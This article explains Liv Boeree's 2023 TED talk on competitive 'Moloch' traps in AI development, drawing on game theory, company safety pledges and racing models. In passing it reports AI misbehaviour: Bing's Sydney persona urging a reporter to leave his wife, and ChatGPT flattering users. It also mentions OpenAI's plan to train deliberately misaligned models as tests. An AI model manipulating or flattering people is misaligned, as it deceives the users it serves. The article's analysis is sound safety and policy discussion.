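# Liv Boeree's TED talk "The dark side of competition in AI" (2023)

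## Liv Boeree and the idea of Moloch before the talk

Liv Boeree, a British science communicator and former poker champion, gave her talk *The dark side of competition in AI* in October 2023 at TEDAI, a TED conference on artificial intelligence in San Francisco. In about twelve minutes, she argued that each company building AI cuts back on safety because its rivals might, and she asked the companies' leaders to compete over safety instead. She calls such a contest Moloch, or a Moloch trap. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The name came to her through a poem and a blog post.

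### The prisoner's dilemma and the lake

The simplest case has two players. Police hold two suspects in separate rooms and press each to inform on the other. If the other suspect stays silent, informing brings a lighter sentence. If the other informs, staying silent brings the heaviest one. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and serve longer than if both had stayed silent. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, with silence called "cooperating" and informing "defecting". Neither suspect has to be stupid or cruel for it to happen. Promising each other beforehand to stay silent wouldn't help much, since each would still do better by breaking the promise.

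A multipolar trap is the same situation with many players and no one able to make them all stop. Boeree explained it using fish farmers in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*. The farms pollute the lake they share. If every farmer pays for a filter, they all earn more in the end, but any one of them can save money by secretly switching the filter off. The example comes from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, who worked it out with figures in Slate Star Codex's *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a repost of his long argument against libertarianism from about five years earlier.

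In his version, a thousand farms share the lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's unfiltered waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so with no filters nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. Then a farmer called Steve disconnects his filter and earns $999, while the others drop to $699. However many farmers have already defected, the next one saves $300 by switching off and loses $1 through his own waste, a gain of $299, and the other 999 farms lose $1 each. Once more than 300 filters are off, even the defectors earn less than the original $700, but any one of them would lose another $299 by switching back on.

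In Alexander's telling, all the farmers except a man called Mike sign a Filter Pact, but Mike earns $999 and his example tempts the rest to leave. The problem is solved when Steve crowns himself King of the Lake and threatens force against anyone without a filter. Alexander had written that no watertight protection against such harms exists apart from government, or things that work just like it. Cognitive Strain's blog post *David Friedman's Answers to the Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2016) excerpts the economist's reply that the sentence would still be true without the exception. Friedman argued that a government also consists of people following their own incentives, and a king of the lake may have his own reasons to let some farmers turn their filters off.

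Boeree's other example is a crowd sitting in a sloping stadium before a concert. A few people near the front stand up for a better view, the row behind them has to stand to see anything, and soon everyone is standing, with tired legs and no better view than before. It's too loud for anyone to organise sitting down again. Most of the crowd stood up only to get back the view they had lost.

### From a god to a blog post

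The Bible links the name Moloch with child sacrifice. In Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), an interview released on 2 November, just after the talk, Boeree tells the podcaster Spencer Greenberg the legend of a cult so set on winning wars that it gave up what it loved most. Writers had used Moloch as a metaphor long before the talk. A group in Munich around 1900 used the name for a person ruled by cold rationalism, according to an encyclopedia entry quoted in Arkimedz's *Understanding Moloch* (2023). In Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" (1956), Moloch, whose blood is money, stands for a civilisation of prisons, armies and smokestacks.

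Alexander took Moloch from a poem by Ginsberg. In *Meditations on Moloch*, published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 30 July 2014, Alexander (2014) used the poem to ask who keeps things as they are if everybody hates them. He imagined a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it. Even if every citizen hated these rules, they would last, because the first person to stop obeying would be killed. Alexander personified the system to show how unlike a person it is, not because he thought a demon was responsible. In a later dialogue on the same theme, *Meditations on Mot*, a character calls Alexander's Moloch the "god of coordination failures".

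The essay runs through fourteen examples, the prisoners and the fish farms among them. In one, rats land on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time on art. They breed until food runs short. Rats that give up art to forage then leave slightly more young than rats that don't, and after enough generations no rat makes any art. Garment makers who cut wages and countries that buy missiles follow the same course. Alexander's general rule is that when a contest rewards one thing, and competitors can get more of it by giving up something else they value, those who make the trade push out those who won't. In the end everyone has made it. Their relative positions are about what they were, and the thing they gave up is gone. (In his last four examples, which include scientific publishing and the US Congress, the competition is weaker and the result is waste, with nobody driven out.)

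Alexander named four things that hold the process back and so allow art and decent wages to exist. Sometimes resources are so plentiful that nobody has to compete very hard. Sometimes physical limits intervene, as when a slaveholder who starves his workers gets less work out of them. Some contests happen to reward pleasing people, as when a coffee plantation needs buyers who like the coffee and workers willing to pick it. And people coordinate through governments, guilds, customs or any other means of enforcing an agreement. He expected technology to weaken most of these restraints. A robot that picks coffee needs no wages, and a machine mind that can copy itself would soon use up any surplus. Better communication might improve coordination, but coordination would fail against anything that held most of the power.

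Alexander put his hope in a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that shared human values and got so far ahead that it could end all competition for good. "Only another god can kill Moloch," he wrote. He rejected a well-run society behind a wall because competitors outside would wear it down. He also rejected a king who had beaten all rivals, because the king's subjects would depend on one man's whims. He recognized that even a superintelligence might not work, writing that "we would be super-doomed" if several such systems were likely to take off at once.

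Boeree's subject nine years later was close to the case Alexander feared. She told Clearer Thinking that Google DeepMind was once alone in the race to AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. OpenAI joined next, followed by Anthropic and Meta. She kept Alexander's account of the trap, but she hopes mostly that people and rules will provide a way out, while he looks to the technology the companies are racing to build.

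The essay may also be too gloomy. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that it seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and argues that niceness can win if they are just 95 per cent selfish. The lake example gives a rough test of this. A farmer who counted a neighbour's dollar as worth five cents of his own would weigh about $50 of harm against his $299 gain, and would still switch off his filter. He would have to count it as about thirty cents to keep the filter on. But this calculation leaves out that real neighbours also talk, remember and shun one another. Boeree leans towards Nintil's view. She thinks people are cooperative by nature, because early tribes threw out members who took too much, and she regards gossip as a powerful tool against Moloch.

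### From poker to AI

Boeree earned a first-class degree in physics with astrophysics at the University of Manchester and planned to continue into research. But she graduated in 2005 with student debt and, as she told the physician Eric Topol in *Liv Boeree*, began applying to television game shows. One taught beginners poker and offered the winner £100,000. She didn't win, but she put physics on hold. In 2010 she won the European Poker Tour's main event in Sanremo and €1.25 million, and in 2017 she and Igor Kurganov, now her husband, won a team event at the World Series of Poker. She is the only woman to have won titles at both. She retired from professional poker in 2019.

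By then she had a second career. Around 2014, a group of Swiss philosophers introduced her and some fellow players to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. That year she co-founded Raising for Effective Giving, which encourages poker players to give to charities chosen on that basis. According to Hear This Idea, it has raised more than $14 million. She has warned about the risks of AI since 2015.

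She credits Alexander's essay with inspiring her to make videos about Moloch. One, *The Beauty Wars*, draws on her own experience with Instagram filters that retouch faces, and another, *The Media Wars*, is about news. Filtered photographs of her got more likes, and once she had seen the filtered version she stopped liking the original. But when she publicly refused to use the filters, she gained followers. She told Greenberg that some traps are harder to escape than others. An influencer can walk away, while a country with ten nuclear weapons facing a rival with a hundred has no real choice. Any argument that invokes Moloch depends a good deal on how hard the particular trap is to escape, which the word itself doesn't specify.

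The AI talk grew out of a year of such conversations. In March 2023 Boeree discussed beauty filters and AI in a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023). That spring the physicist Max Tegmark also used the word "Moloch" several times on Lex Fridman's podcast while discussing a call to slow AI development, which prompted Arkimedz to find out what it meant. Boeree's own podcast about good and bad competition, Win-Win, was new that autumn.

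Boeree made one real change to Alexander's idea by including the state of mind that starts a trap, because somebody has to be self-interested enough to defect first. In his essay, the garment maker has no choice. If incentives alone explain the trap, the only way out is to redesign the rules. In Boeree's version, the players can also come to see where their behaviour leads and accept a short-term loss. She told Greenberg that, for the news business, both solutions seemed "equally impossible, frankly".

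### Telling good competition from bad

Boeree likes competition but objects to some kinds of it. She told Clearer Thinking that her test is whether the reward to the individual player matches the good of the whole. (She calls this alignment, a word AI researchers use to mean making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend.) The Olympics pass because the athletes' rivalry entertains most of the world. The rivalry between teams at the CERN laboratory to find the Higgs boson also passes, and there each team checked the other's results as well. An example that fails her test is a contest to build the most addictive social network.

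The test is hard to apply. Boeree admitted that deciding what counts as good takes moral philosophy and some guesswork. It is also unclear who belongs to "the whole". Greenberg remarked that the prisoner's dilemma is an odd model, because the public may want both prisoners in jail. What is good for the players can be bad for everybody else, as when companies agree to fix prices. In Boeree's examples, the stadium crowd hurts itself, while a company that lets plastic wash into the sea mostly hurts other people. The difference affects the remedy, because competitors who suffer from their own contest have a reason to want a pact, while those who pass the damage on to outsiders may have none.

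Greenberg then raised doping, the weak point in her Olympic example. Athletes would be better off if none of them took drugs, but each has a strong reason to cheat. Together they worked out what keeps such a contest clean. Greenberg first suggested that doping stops making sense if tests catch nearly everyone and the penalties are heavy, or if the drugs are expensive or dangerous enough. In the lake example, the fine has to outweigh the $299 gain from cheating even though some cheats escape it, so if an inspector catches one cheat in ten each month, the fine must be more than $2,990.

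Boeree also wanted competitors to have better information about one another. If a runner thinks each of thirty rivals has an independent 5 per cent chance of doping, the chance that at least one of them is doping is nearly four in five. The runner can then easily excuse their own cheating as catching up. Better testing therefore deters cheats and reassures honest runners. She also wanted oversight by a body that can get everyone to coordinate.

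Finally, Greenberg added commitment in advance. If every team could prove to the others that it would stay clean, the problem would go away, and the same kind of proof would resolve the prisoner's dilemma. Alexander's Filter Pact lacked such proof. Greenberg and Boeree were both interested in cryptographic methods that let one party prove a claim without revealing anything else, and Greenberg mentioned a proposal to verify that an object is a nuclear warhead without exposing its design. Boeree counted all this as a form of coordination, which she thought works best with both a central authority and arrangements among the players themselves. She thought the number of people involved made doping very hard to stop, even though the Olympics have a governing body, national committees and a list of forbidden drugs.

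## What the talk argues, step by step

Boeree began with competition that works. Carmakers compete on safety and solar firms on panel efficiency, and in the long run everyone gains. The car example depends on buyers being able to compare safety, which they can do partly because governments crash cars and publish the results, as the US government began to do in the late 1970s. Before that, a carmaker could spend heavily on a stronger frame and have little evidence to show customers that the car was safer.

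### Filters, headlines and pollution

Boeree's first example of competition gone wrong was the AI beauty filter. Social networks encourage the filters because retouched faces hold people's attention and bring in advertising. Influencers use them to win followers, but once most of them do, the advantage almost disappears, and anyone who stops while the others continue expects to fall behind. Boeree blamed the filters for body dysmorphia (an obsessive worry about flaws in one's looks) among young people.

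Research supports part of this. Jennifer Mills and colleagues (2018), in *"Selfie" Harm*, randomly assigned 110 female students to three groups. One group posted an untouched selfie, another posted one they could retake and retouch first, and the third posted nothing. Both groups that posted selfies felt more anxious and less attractive afterwards than the group that didn't. Being able to retouch the picture did not prevent the harm, but posting a selfie may cause much of it with or without a filter. The experiment also measured passing moods rather than body dysmorphia, which is a psychiatric diagnosis.

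Boeree next argued that more news outlets competing for readers should have produced better journalism. Instead, headlines that stir up fear or anger go viral, and editors who refuse to write them lose readers to competitors who do. As a result, the public trusts the press less and finds it harder to tell what is true, which she considered a serious problem for democracy.

Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) tested the commercial part of this claim in *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption*. The website Upworthy had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same story, so the researchers could isolate the effect of the wording. They had about 105,000 versions, with 370 million views and 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent. At the site's average rate, that is a rise from about 154 clicks per 10,000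 views to about 158. No editor would notice this on a single story, but a site that tests every headline and keeps the winner will become more negative even if nobody intends it.

The results for specific emotions fit her account less well. Sad words drew clicks, angry words made no clear difference, and fearful words put readers off slightly. Anger may, however, encourage sharing more than clicking.

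Boeree then extended the pattern to plastic waste, deforestation and greenhouse gases. No packaging company wants plastic in the sea but, as she explained to Topol, an executive who pays for cleaner packaging expects competitors to keep using the cheap kind. The sea would end up about as dirty anyway, and the executive's company would only have higher costs. Boeree didn't think capitalism alone was to blame, because governments get caught in such contests too.

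She found the usual terms for this pattern abstract and clunky, so she told the legend of Moloch to make it easier to recognise. In the legend, a cult sacrifices its children to win wars, just as editors give up their integrity for clicks and polluters give up the natural world for profit.

### The race between AI companies

AI companies compete for computing power, funding and the most talented researchers. They all feel pressure to move fast, so work that slows them down is at risk. Boeree worried most about the risk to safety testing, which she described to Topol as "slow boring stuff".

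Boeree's argument centres on a well-intentioned chief executive who trusts the company's own team to build powerful AI safely if it has enough time. But if the company goes slowly, a less careful rival may deploy its system first, so the executive speeds up and cuts back on testing.

An example with invented numbers shows why this can seem reasonable. Suppose the executive thinks the chance of a disaster is 5 per cent if the company builds its system slowly, 10 per cent if it hurries, and 20 per cent if the rival gets there first. Going slowly means the rival wins, so hurrying appears to halve the danger. If the rival's chief executive makes the same estimates with the companies reversed, both companies hurry, even though both executives would have preferred that neither did.

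The lake farmer who switches off his filter knows he's making money at his neighbours' expense. The AI executive may honestly believe that speeding up protects everyone, which is harder to talk someone out of. But that belief depends on each company thinking it is more careful than the other, and at least one of them must be wrong.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said on the TEDAI stage, "If I had a magic wand to slow things down, I'd use it," but added that he didn't have one, according to Topol's *The TED AI Conference*. Since 2009, Legg has put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent.

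Investors make the executive's position worse. Many AI companies began with a mission to benefit humanity, but most also have to satisfy investors who want a quick return. Boeree expected this conflict to matter more as the systems grew more powerful. She compared the arrival of AGI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and thought it deserved more reverence than a corporate contest for users.

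Her argument also depends on safety being difficult. She told Topol that if making powerful AI do what people want were trivially easy, she would want more competition, because it would bring the benefits sooner. But if it's hard, competition only moves AI faster in the wrong direction. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher who opened the conference, was much more hopeful. He argued that AI's problems would recede and that it would not wipe out humanity. If Ng is right, the race Boeree described is mostly beneficial.

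In reply to such optimism, she cited GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. She said OpenAI had tested it for six months, yet within three days of its release the public was finding behaviour the company hadn't intended. This supports her view that safety is hard, but it fits less well with her claim that the race leads companies to cut testing, since OpenAI spent half a year on it during the race. OpenAI might have tested for longer without rivals, but we can't tell from this example.

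### Making Google dance

To show the mood of the race, Boeree quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, without naming him. In February 2023, he and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced a version of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, with AI built in. Nadella called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and said he hoped it would come out and show that it could dance, as Bove reported in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (2023). "And I want people to know that we made them dance," he said.

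Nadella had good commercial reasons to want a scramble. Google held about 93 per cent of the search market and Bing just over 3 per cent, so Microsoft had much more to gain than to lose. Google had been on "code red" since OpenAI launched ChatGPT the previous November, and it unveiled its own chatbot, Bard, the same week Microsoft unveiled the new Bing.

The remark struck Boeree because it reminded her of herself. When she was learning poker in her early twenties, she needed what she described to Topol as an almost psychopathic willingness to go for an opponent's throat. She still thinks this attitude is fine at a poker table, where the rules are clear, everyone has chosen to play, and the game does little harm to anyone else. But a company building AGI may endanger people who never agreed to take part, and its leaders may not be able to control what they build. She didn't want people with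 that attitude in charge of building AGI.

Nadella's remark shows that he enjoyed the contest, but it is weak evidence that anyone cut back on safety. He was talking about search engines, and that week both companies were still limiting their new products to testers. Investors also punished a visible mistake when Bard got a fact wrong in a promotional video, and Google's market value fell by more than $100 billion. But they would have found it much harder to see that a company had skipped a test for some rare and dangerous ability.

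Boeree didn't think replacing ruthless leaders with wise ones would be enough. She told Topol that even "perfectly enlightened" chief executives would face the same dilemma, so both the attitude and the incentives had to change.

### Two past escapes

She gave saving the ozone layer and cutting the number of nuclear weapons as examples of countries coordinating to escape a trap. The ozone layer is the better example of a lasting escape, although it was an easier problem than it looks.

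Refrigerators and spray cans once used chemicals called CFCs, which damage the layer of the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could develop and sell substitutes. The treaty also banned members from trading CFCs with countries outside it, so the disadvantage of staying out grew as more countries joined. In Alexander's story of the lake, by contrast, Mike refuses to join the Filter Pact and gets richer. Richer members of the treaty later set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs.

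The economist Scott Barrett (2003), in *Environment and Statecraft*, gives the trade restrictions much of the credit for getting countries to join and stay. He also notes that the United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, because the expected benefit of preventing skin cancers far exceeded the cost. The most important country in the negotiations therefore never faced a full prisoner's dilemma, unlike the farmers on Alexander's lake, none of whom would gain by acting alone.

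Like the ozone case, AI involves few leading producers. But it has no equivalent of the substitute chemicals, because a company that holds back its strongest model has only a weaker one to sell.

The nuclear arms race is closer to the AI race, since in both, each side fears what the other will do with an advantage. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and about 12,500 when Boeree spoke. Most of that fall came as the Cold War was ending, when the two main rivals had become less afraid of each other. It is hard to say how much of the fall nuclear treaties caused.

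The treaties have since ended. New START, the last one limiting the American and Russian long-range arsenals, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and gave each the right to inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, eight months before the talk, though it said it would keep to the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021. It expired on 5 February 2026, so any later limit depends on a new agreement or each side's own restraint. Even at its best, arms control left both countries with enough weapons to destroy each other, so it made this trap less dangerous but didn't free them from it.

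### What she asked of the leaders

Boeree thought that smart regulation could help, but that the people already in the AI race had the most influence over it. She told Topol that chatbots might soon give a would-be terrorist biological knowledge that used to take years of training, so she didn't want access to be completely free. But she also feared a central authority that decided who could read what, and she admitted that she didn't know how regulators could avoid both.

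So Boeree appealed to the leaders of the AI companies to acknowledge the risks of their technology and the destructive incentives around it. She said they would need something like a god's wisdom to handle the power they were building. She wanted leaders willing to "flip" Moloch's playbook by giving up some of their chance of winning for everyone's good. A reader who quoted that phrase under her forum post, *TED talk on Moloch and AI*, doubted that willingness would be enough.

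She gave credit to three companies. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (2023) had taken effect on 19 September, four weeks before the talk. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how much they could contribute to a catastrophe on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Level 1 covered harmless systems such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at Level 2. A model would reach Level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely, or if it passed half of a set of tests for the skills needed to survive and copy itself without human help.

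Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised not to release a Level 3 model if expert testers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. It also committed to "pause the scaling", or delay releasing new models, whenever its ability to build them got ahead of its safety measures. It hadn't yet defined Level 4, but promised to do so before training any Level 3 model.

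One footnote addresses the kind of trap Boeree described. Anthropic would measure a model's danger against what people could already do with tools such as search engines. It excluded other companies' language models from that baseline, so a rival's dangerous product could not excuse its own. In its announcement, Anthropic hoped that other leading companies would adopt the same standard and create a "race to the top", in which companies would have to solve the safety problems before building stronger models. But Anthropic had written the rules itself, and its board could change them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic had set up to help oversee the company.

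The second pledge came from OpenAI, which promised in *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning AI much smarter than people. It gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems. A new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would first build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then have it work on alignment using large amounts of computing power. To check their methods, they planned to train some misaligned models on purpose and see whether their tests detected them.

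The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the total later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2 per cent of it. It also didn't specify a yearly amount. A source told Fortune (2024) that the team never learned whether to expect 20 per cent a year or 5, and other sources agreed that it received nothing close to the promised amount.

Boeree's third example was Google DeepMind, which had made no comparable promise about the future. She praised its record in science, especially AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. DeepMind had released the program's code and opened a free database of its predictions, as its chief executive Hassabis recounted in *AlphaFold reveals the structure of the protein universe* (2022). This was generous, and it shows that an AI company can sometimes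 put science ahead of sales, but not whether DeepMind would slow down if a rival were about to overtake it in the race to AGI.

Boeree was cautious about all three. When Topol went back over the list with her, he recalled her saying that these were still just words that nobody had yet seen turn into action. She wanted the companies to go further and compete to set the toughest security criteria and put the most into alignment research.

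Such a contest would need something like the published crash tests that let carmakers compete on safety. Shares of computing power would be easy to compare only if companies published their figures and counted them in the same way. Security criteria are harder to compare, because a company can write strict rules for dangers it doesn't expect soon, or loose ones for those it does. Without an outside tester, customers and investors would mostly be relying on the companies' own promises.

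Boeree ended the talk by saying that getting AGI wrong could bring an unimaginable catastrophe, while getting it right could help people escape Moloch's other traps. The second possibility is close to Alexander's hope for a friendly superintelligence. She named Moloch as the real enemy, not any one company or chief executive, and closed with the appeal "Don't hate the players, change the game."

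## Responses to the talk, and whether the AI race is the trap it describes

TED put Boeree's talk online on 9 November 2023, and the TED Talks Daily podcast released it on 8 December. The organisers of TEDxTallinn, in Estonia, posted it under a more alarming title, *The deadly trap that could create an AI catastrophe*. The talk drew little published response. The most useful criticism came from a short thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Boeree asked readers for feedback and help spreading the video.

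One reader there, who works on AI alignment and game theory, thought almost all of the talk was solid but found the part about company leaders speculative. Boeree had implied that the way out depends on whether leaders are willing to stop playing Moloch's game. The reader pointed out that leaders who tried might just get fired and achieve nothing, and thought it mattered more how much a leader would lose by showing restraint. The reader wanted her to call for conditions that let companies compete on safety, instead of telling them that they should.

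Boeree's best answer is in the interview Topol published in January 2024, where she told him that leaders' attitudes and incentives both have to change. (The interview's page dates the conversation to 8 January 2023, nine months before the talk they were discussing.) She thereby conceded a good part of the objection, but she didn't explain how to make restraint less of a disadvantage.

In The Last Invention's *The Scouts* (2025), a podcast episode released on 13 November, Boeree said that some of the lab leaders she knew would like to test their products for longer. But if they wait, they may lose engineers who want to work on the latest models. She wanted people to put pressure on these leaders but also to have some sympathy for them.

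Boeree also blamed three other failures on companies releasing models that weren't ready. Microsoft's new Bing, the product behind Nadella's remark about making Google dance, had a persona called Sydney that tried to get a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Google's image generator produced pictures of black Nazis, and ChatGPT flattered its users for a time. Rivalry is a likely reason, but a company can also miss a fault because nobody thought to look for it. Boeree herself said that six months of testing had not caught the fault in GPT-4.

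By then she was asking for more than a change of attitude from the companies. She wanted the United States and China to try every diplomatic option before racing each other, and she called herself a "wisdom accelerator", meaning someone who wants people to build new institutions first and let those guide the technology. People also still use the image of Moloch. The Future of Life Institute's September 2026 podcast episode, *Visualizing Moloch*, is about a short film on the AI race. This is weak evidence of the talk's influence, because Alexander's essay had made the name popular long before the talk.

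Topol also raised the more hopeful view of Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who expected humans to stay in charge as AI improved. Boeree hoped they were right but hadn't heard a compelling argument for it. She thought even a small chance of disaster put the burden of proof on the builders, because many of the people at risk had no part in the gamble. She said neither man had a good answer about chatbots that might help someone make a pathogen or find a DNA supplier with lax checks. She wanted something like airtight proof that a system will do what its makers want. No complex technology meets that standard, so applying it strictly would stop the race altogether, which is more than she asked for in the talk.

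Whether two AI companies are in a trap, a milder problem of trust, or neither also depends on how likely a disaster is and how much they would lose from it.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled the race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), ten years before Boeree described it. In the model, each team is randomly assigned a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

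A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. Its payoff if a rival's AI works depends on its "enmity" towards the other teams. At an enmity of 0, it doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Two teams with an enmity of 1, which know only that each team's skill could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, both settle on a safety level of 0.5. If one of them cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by a point. A win is worth 0.5, because half of wins end in disaster, so the team gains half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now a point riskier, so it also loses half a point. Neither team gains by changing its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time and so has less to lose by cutting safety. The chance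 of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

An enmity of 1 is extreme, and halving it removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent for five. That supports Boeree's complaint about leaders who want to make their rivals dance, because teams that are less bothered by losing take fewer risks even if nothing else about the race changes. It also supports her view that a better attitude won't be enough, at least when many teams are racing.

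More information can also make disaster more likely. Suppose skill matters more, so that it can lie anywhere between 0 and 2, and two teams again have an enmity of 1. If neither team knows anything about skill, both choose full safety. If each knows only its own skill, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent, and if each knows both teams' skill, it is 42 per cent. A team that knows it's weak has a reason to take more risk. A leading team that knows its rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay in front, and a lead of 0.3 allows it a safety level of only 0.3. Teams that don't know how they compare are more cautious, because they might win anyway.

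This seems to conflict with Boeree's wish for competitors to know more about each other, though she was talking about cheating, such as runners doping, and the information in this model is about skill. Armstrong and colleagues also let each team choose its level of safety only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, two firms can keep adjusting their speed. According to a summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for those firms to keep to a slower pace. Secrecy may make a team less likely to rush, but it also makes a rival's promise to slow down hard to check.

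In the 2013 model, a team can remove all the danger by being careful enough. This leaves out one of Boeree's main worries, that nobody yet knows how to make a very powerful AI safe. If that is true, even a careful winner is dangerous, and winning is worth less.

### When racing stops paying

The usual defence of racing to build AI is that if we don't build it, our rivals will. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this defence assumes the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Grace (2022) had challenged that assumption in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, ten months before the talk.

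Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, began with an ordinary arms race. Weapons cost one unit, and a side with more of them takes all ten of the other side's units. Building is always the better choice. She then changed the rules so that if anyone builds, everyone loses everything. Having a rival is then no reason to build, because the winner would die too. She compared avoiding such a machine to not eating sand, which people around the world do without needing a treaty.

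Few people are that pessimistic, so she also tried a 50 per cent chance of destruction if anyone builds. The expected loss is then 1 for a side that builds alone, 6 for each side if both build, and 10 for a side that holds back while the other builds. Each side now does best by doing what the other does.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either could leave and catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag as long as the other stays. With Grace's numbers, the race is a stag hunt only if the chance of destruction is between 45 and 90 per cent. Grace says the median AI researcher puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent. But the race can be a stag hunt at much lower risks if the harm from a disaster would far outweigh the value of the prize.

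For example, suppose two labs can each be careful or fast. Winning is worth 10 and losing 0, but a disaster wipes out the prize and gives each lab a loss of L. If both labs make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one is fast, it wins. The chance of disaster is 2 per cent if both are careful, 18 per cent if only one is fast, and 20 per cent if both are fast. When L is 10, two careful labs can each expect 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 10, or 4.7. The same method gives the other results.

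| This lab | Its rival | Chance of disaster | This lab's payoff if L = 10 | This lab's payoff if L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 2% | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Fast | Careful | 18% | 6.4 | −0.8 |
| Careful | Fast | 18% | −1.8 | −9.0 |
| Fast | Fast | 20% | 2.0 | −6.0 |

At L = 10 the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. A lab gains 1.7 by going fast if its rival is careful and 3.8 if its rival is fast, so both go fast and get 2 each instead of 4.7. Boeree's appeal to leaders would fail here. A leader who listened to her would lose the race to the other lab, and if two leaders exchanged promises, each would gain by breaking their own. The labs would need a penalty for going fast, like the fine on the lake, and it would have to be more than 3.8.

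At L = 50, the game is a stag hunt. A lab whose rival is careful gets 3.9 by being careful too and loses 0.8 by racing. Both labs may still race, but only because each fears the other will. An appeal could work here, and so could talks, inspections or anything else that gives the labs good reason to trust each other. Being careful is the better bet for a lab that thinks its rival is more than about 39 per cent likely to be careful. At L = 25, that threshold rises to about 83 per cent.

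The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when L reaches about 21. When L is above 200, being careful is best whatever the rival does, and a leader who understood the danger would not need to be persuaded to be careful.

L is the loss as the lab itself counts it, so it depends on the leader's mindset. A leader who thinks only about the company may put it at 10, while one who also counts the harm to everyone else may put it at 50 or far higher. Boeree's call for wiser leaders could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but it would have to reach every leader. If one leader puts L at 10 and the other at 50, the first will race whatever the other does, and the second, knowing this, will race too, because losing 6 is better than losing 9.

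The forum reader's objection fits here too. At L = 50, a leader with a careful rival gains 4.7 by being careful. If the leader would be fired for holding back, and counts that as a loss of more than 4.7, the leader will race even though the company would be better off if both labs were careful.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a gloomier answer than Grace's. It argues that because a catastrophe would hit both competitors whoever caused it, it cancels out when each decides what to do, leaving only the fear of being beaten. In the example, most of the risk does cancel when the rival is fast, since a careful lab still faces an 18 per cent chance of disaster and racing adds only 2 points. That is why L has to reach 200 before the lab would hold back alone. If racing added nothing, the lab would race however large L was. But when the rival is careful, racing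 adds 16 points, which don't cancel. With many labs instead of two, each one's restraint probably does less to reduce the danger, and the race becomes more like the lake, where a farmer's own waste costs him only a dollar.

Grace also doubted that racing is the best strategy because safety research can help a rival too. In one of her models, your rival puts everything into speed and gets half the benefit of your safety work. If you put everything into safety, you have no chance of winning, and you think your rival is somewhat more likely than you to misuse a victory. AI that doesn't share human aims has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom. Putting everything into safety is still your best choice, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely yourself. Grace thought her models probably weren't very good, and their answers change with the numbers.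 This result depends on the rival using what it learns, so the alignment research that Boeree wanted companies to compete over would do more good if they published it.

Real labs also make these choices repeatedly and can react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In its model, knowledge of how to make AI safe improves at a steady rate. Under one strategy, the firm in front races to a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe, then waits until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. The firm behind always races, and two firms that are level pause together unless they have already gone too far. So profit-seeking firms could slow down by themselves, but they could also end up racing, even if safety knowledge improves almost as fast as AI. More money for alignment research,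 one of Boeree's requests, might therefore make the race less deadly without ending it.

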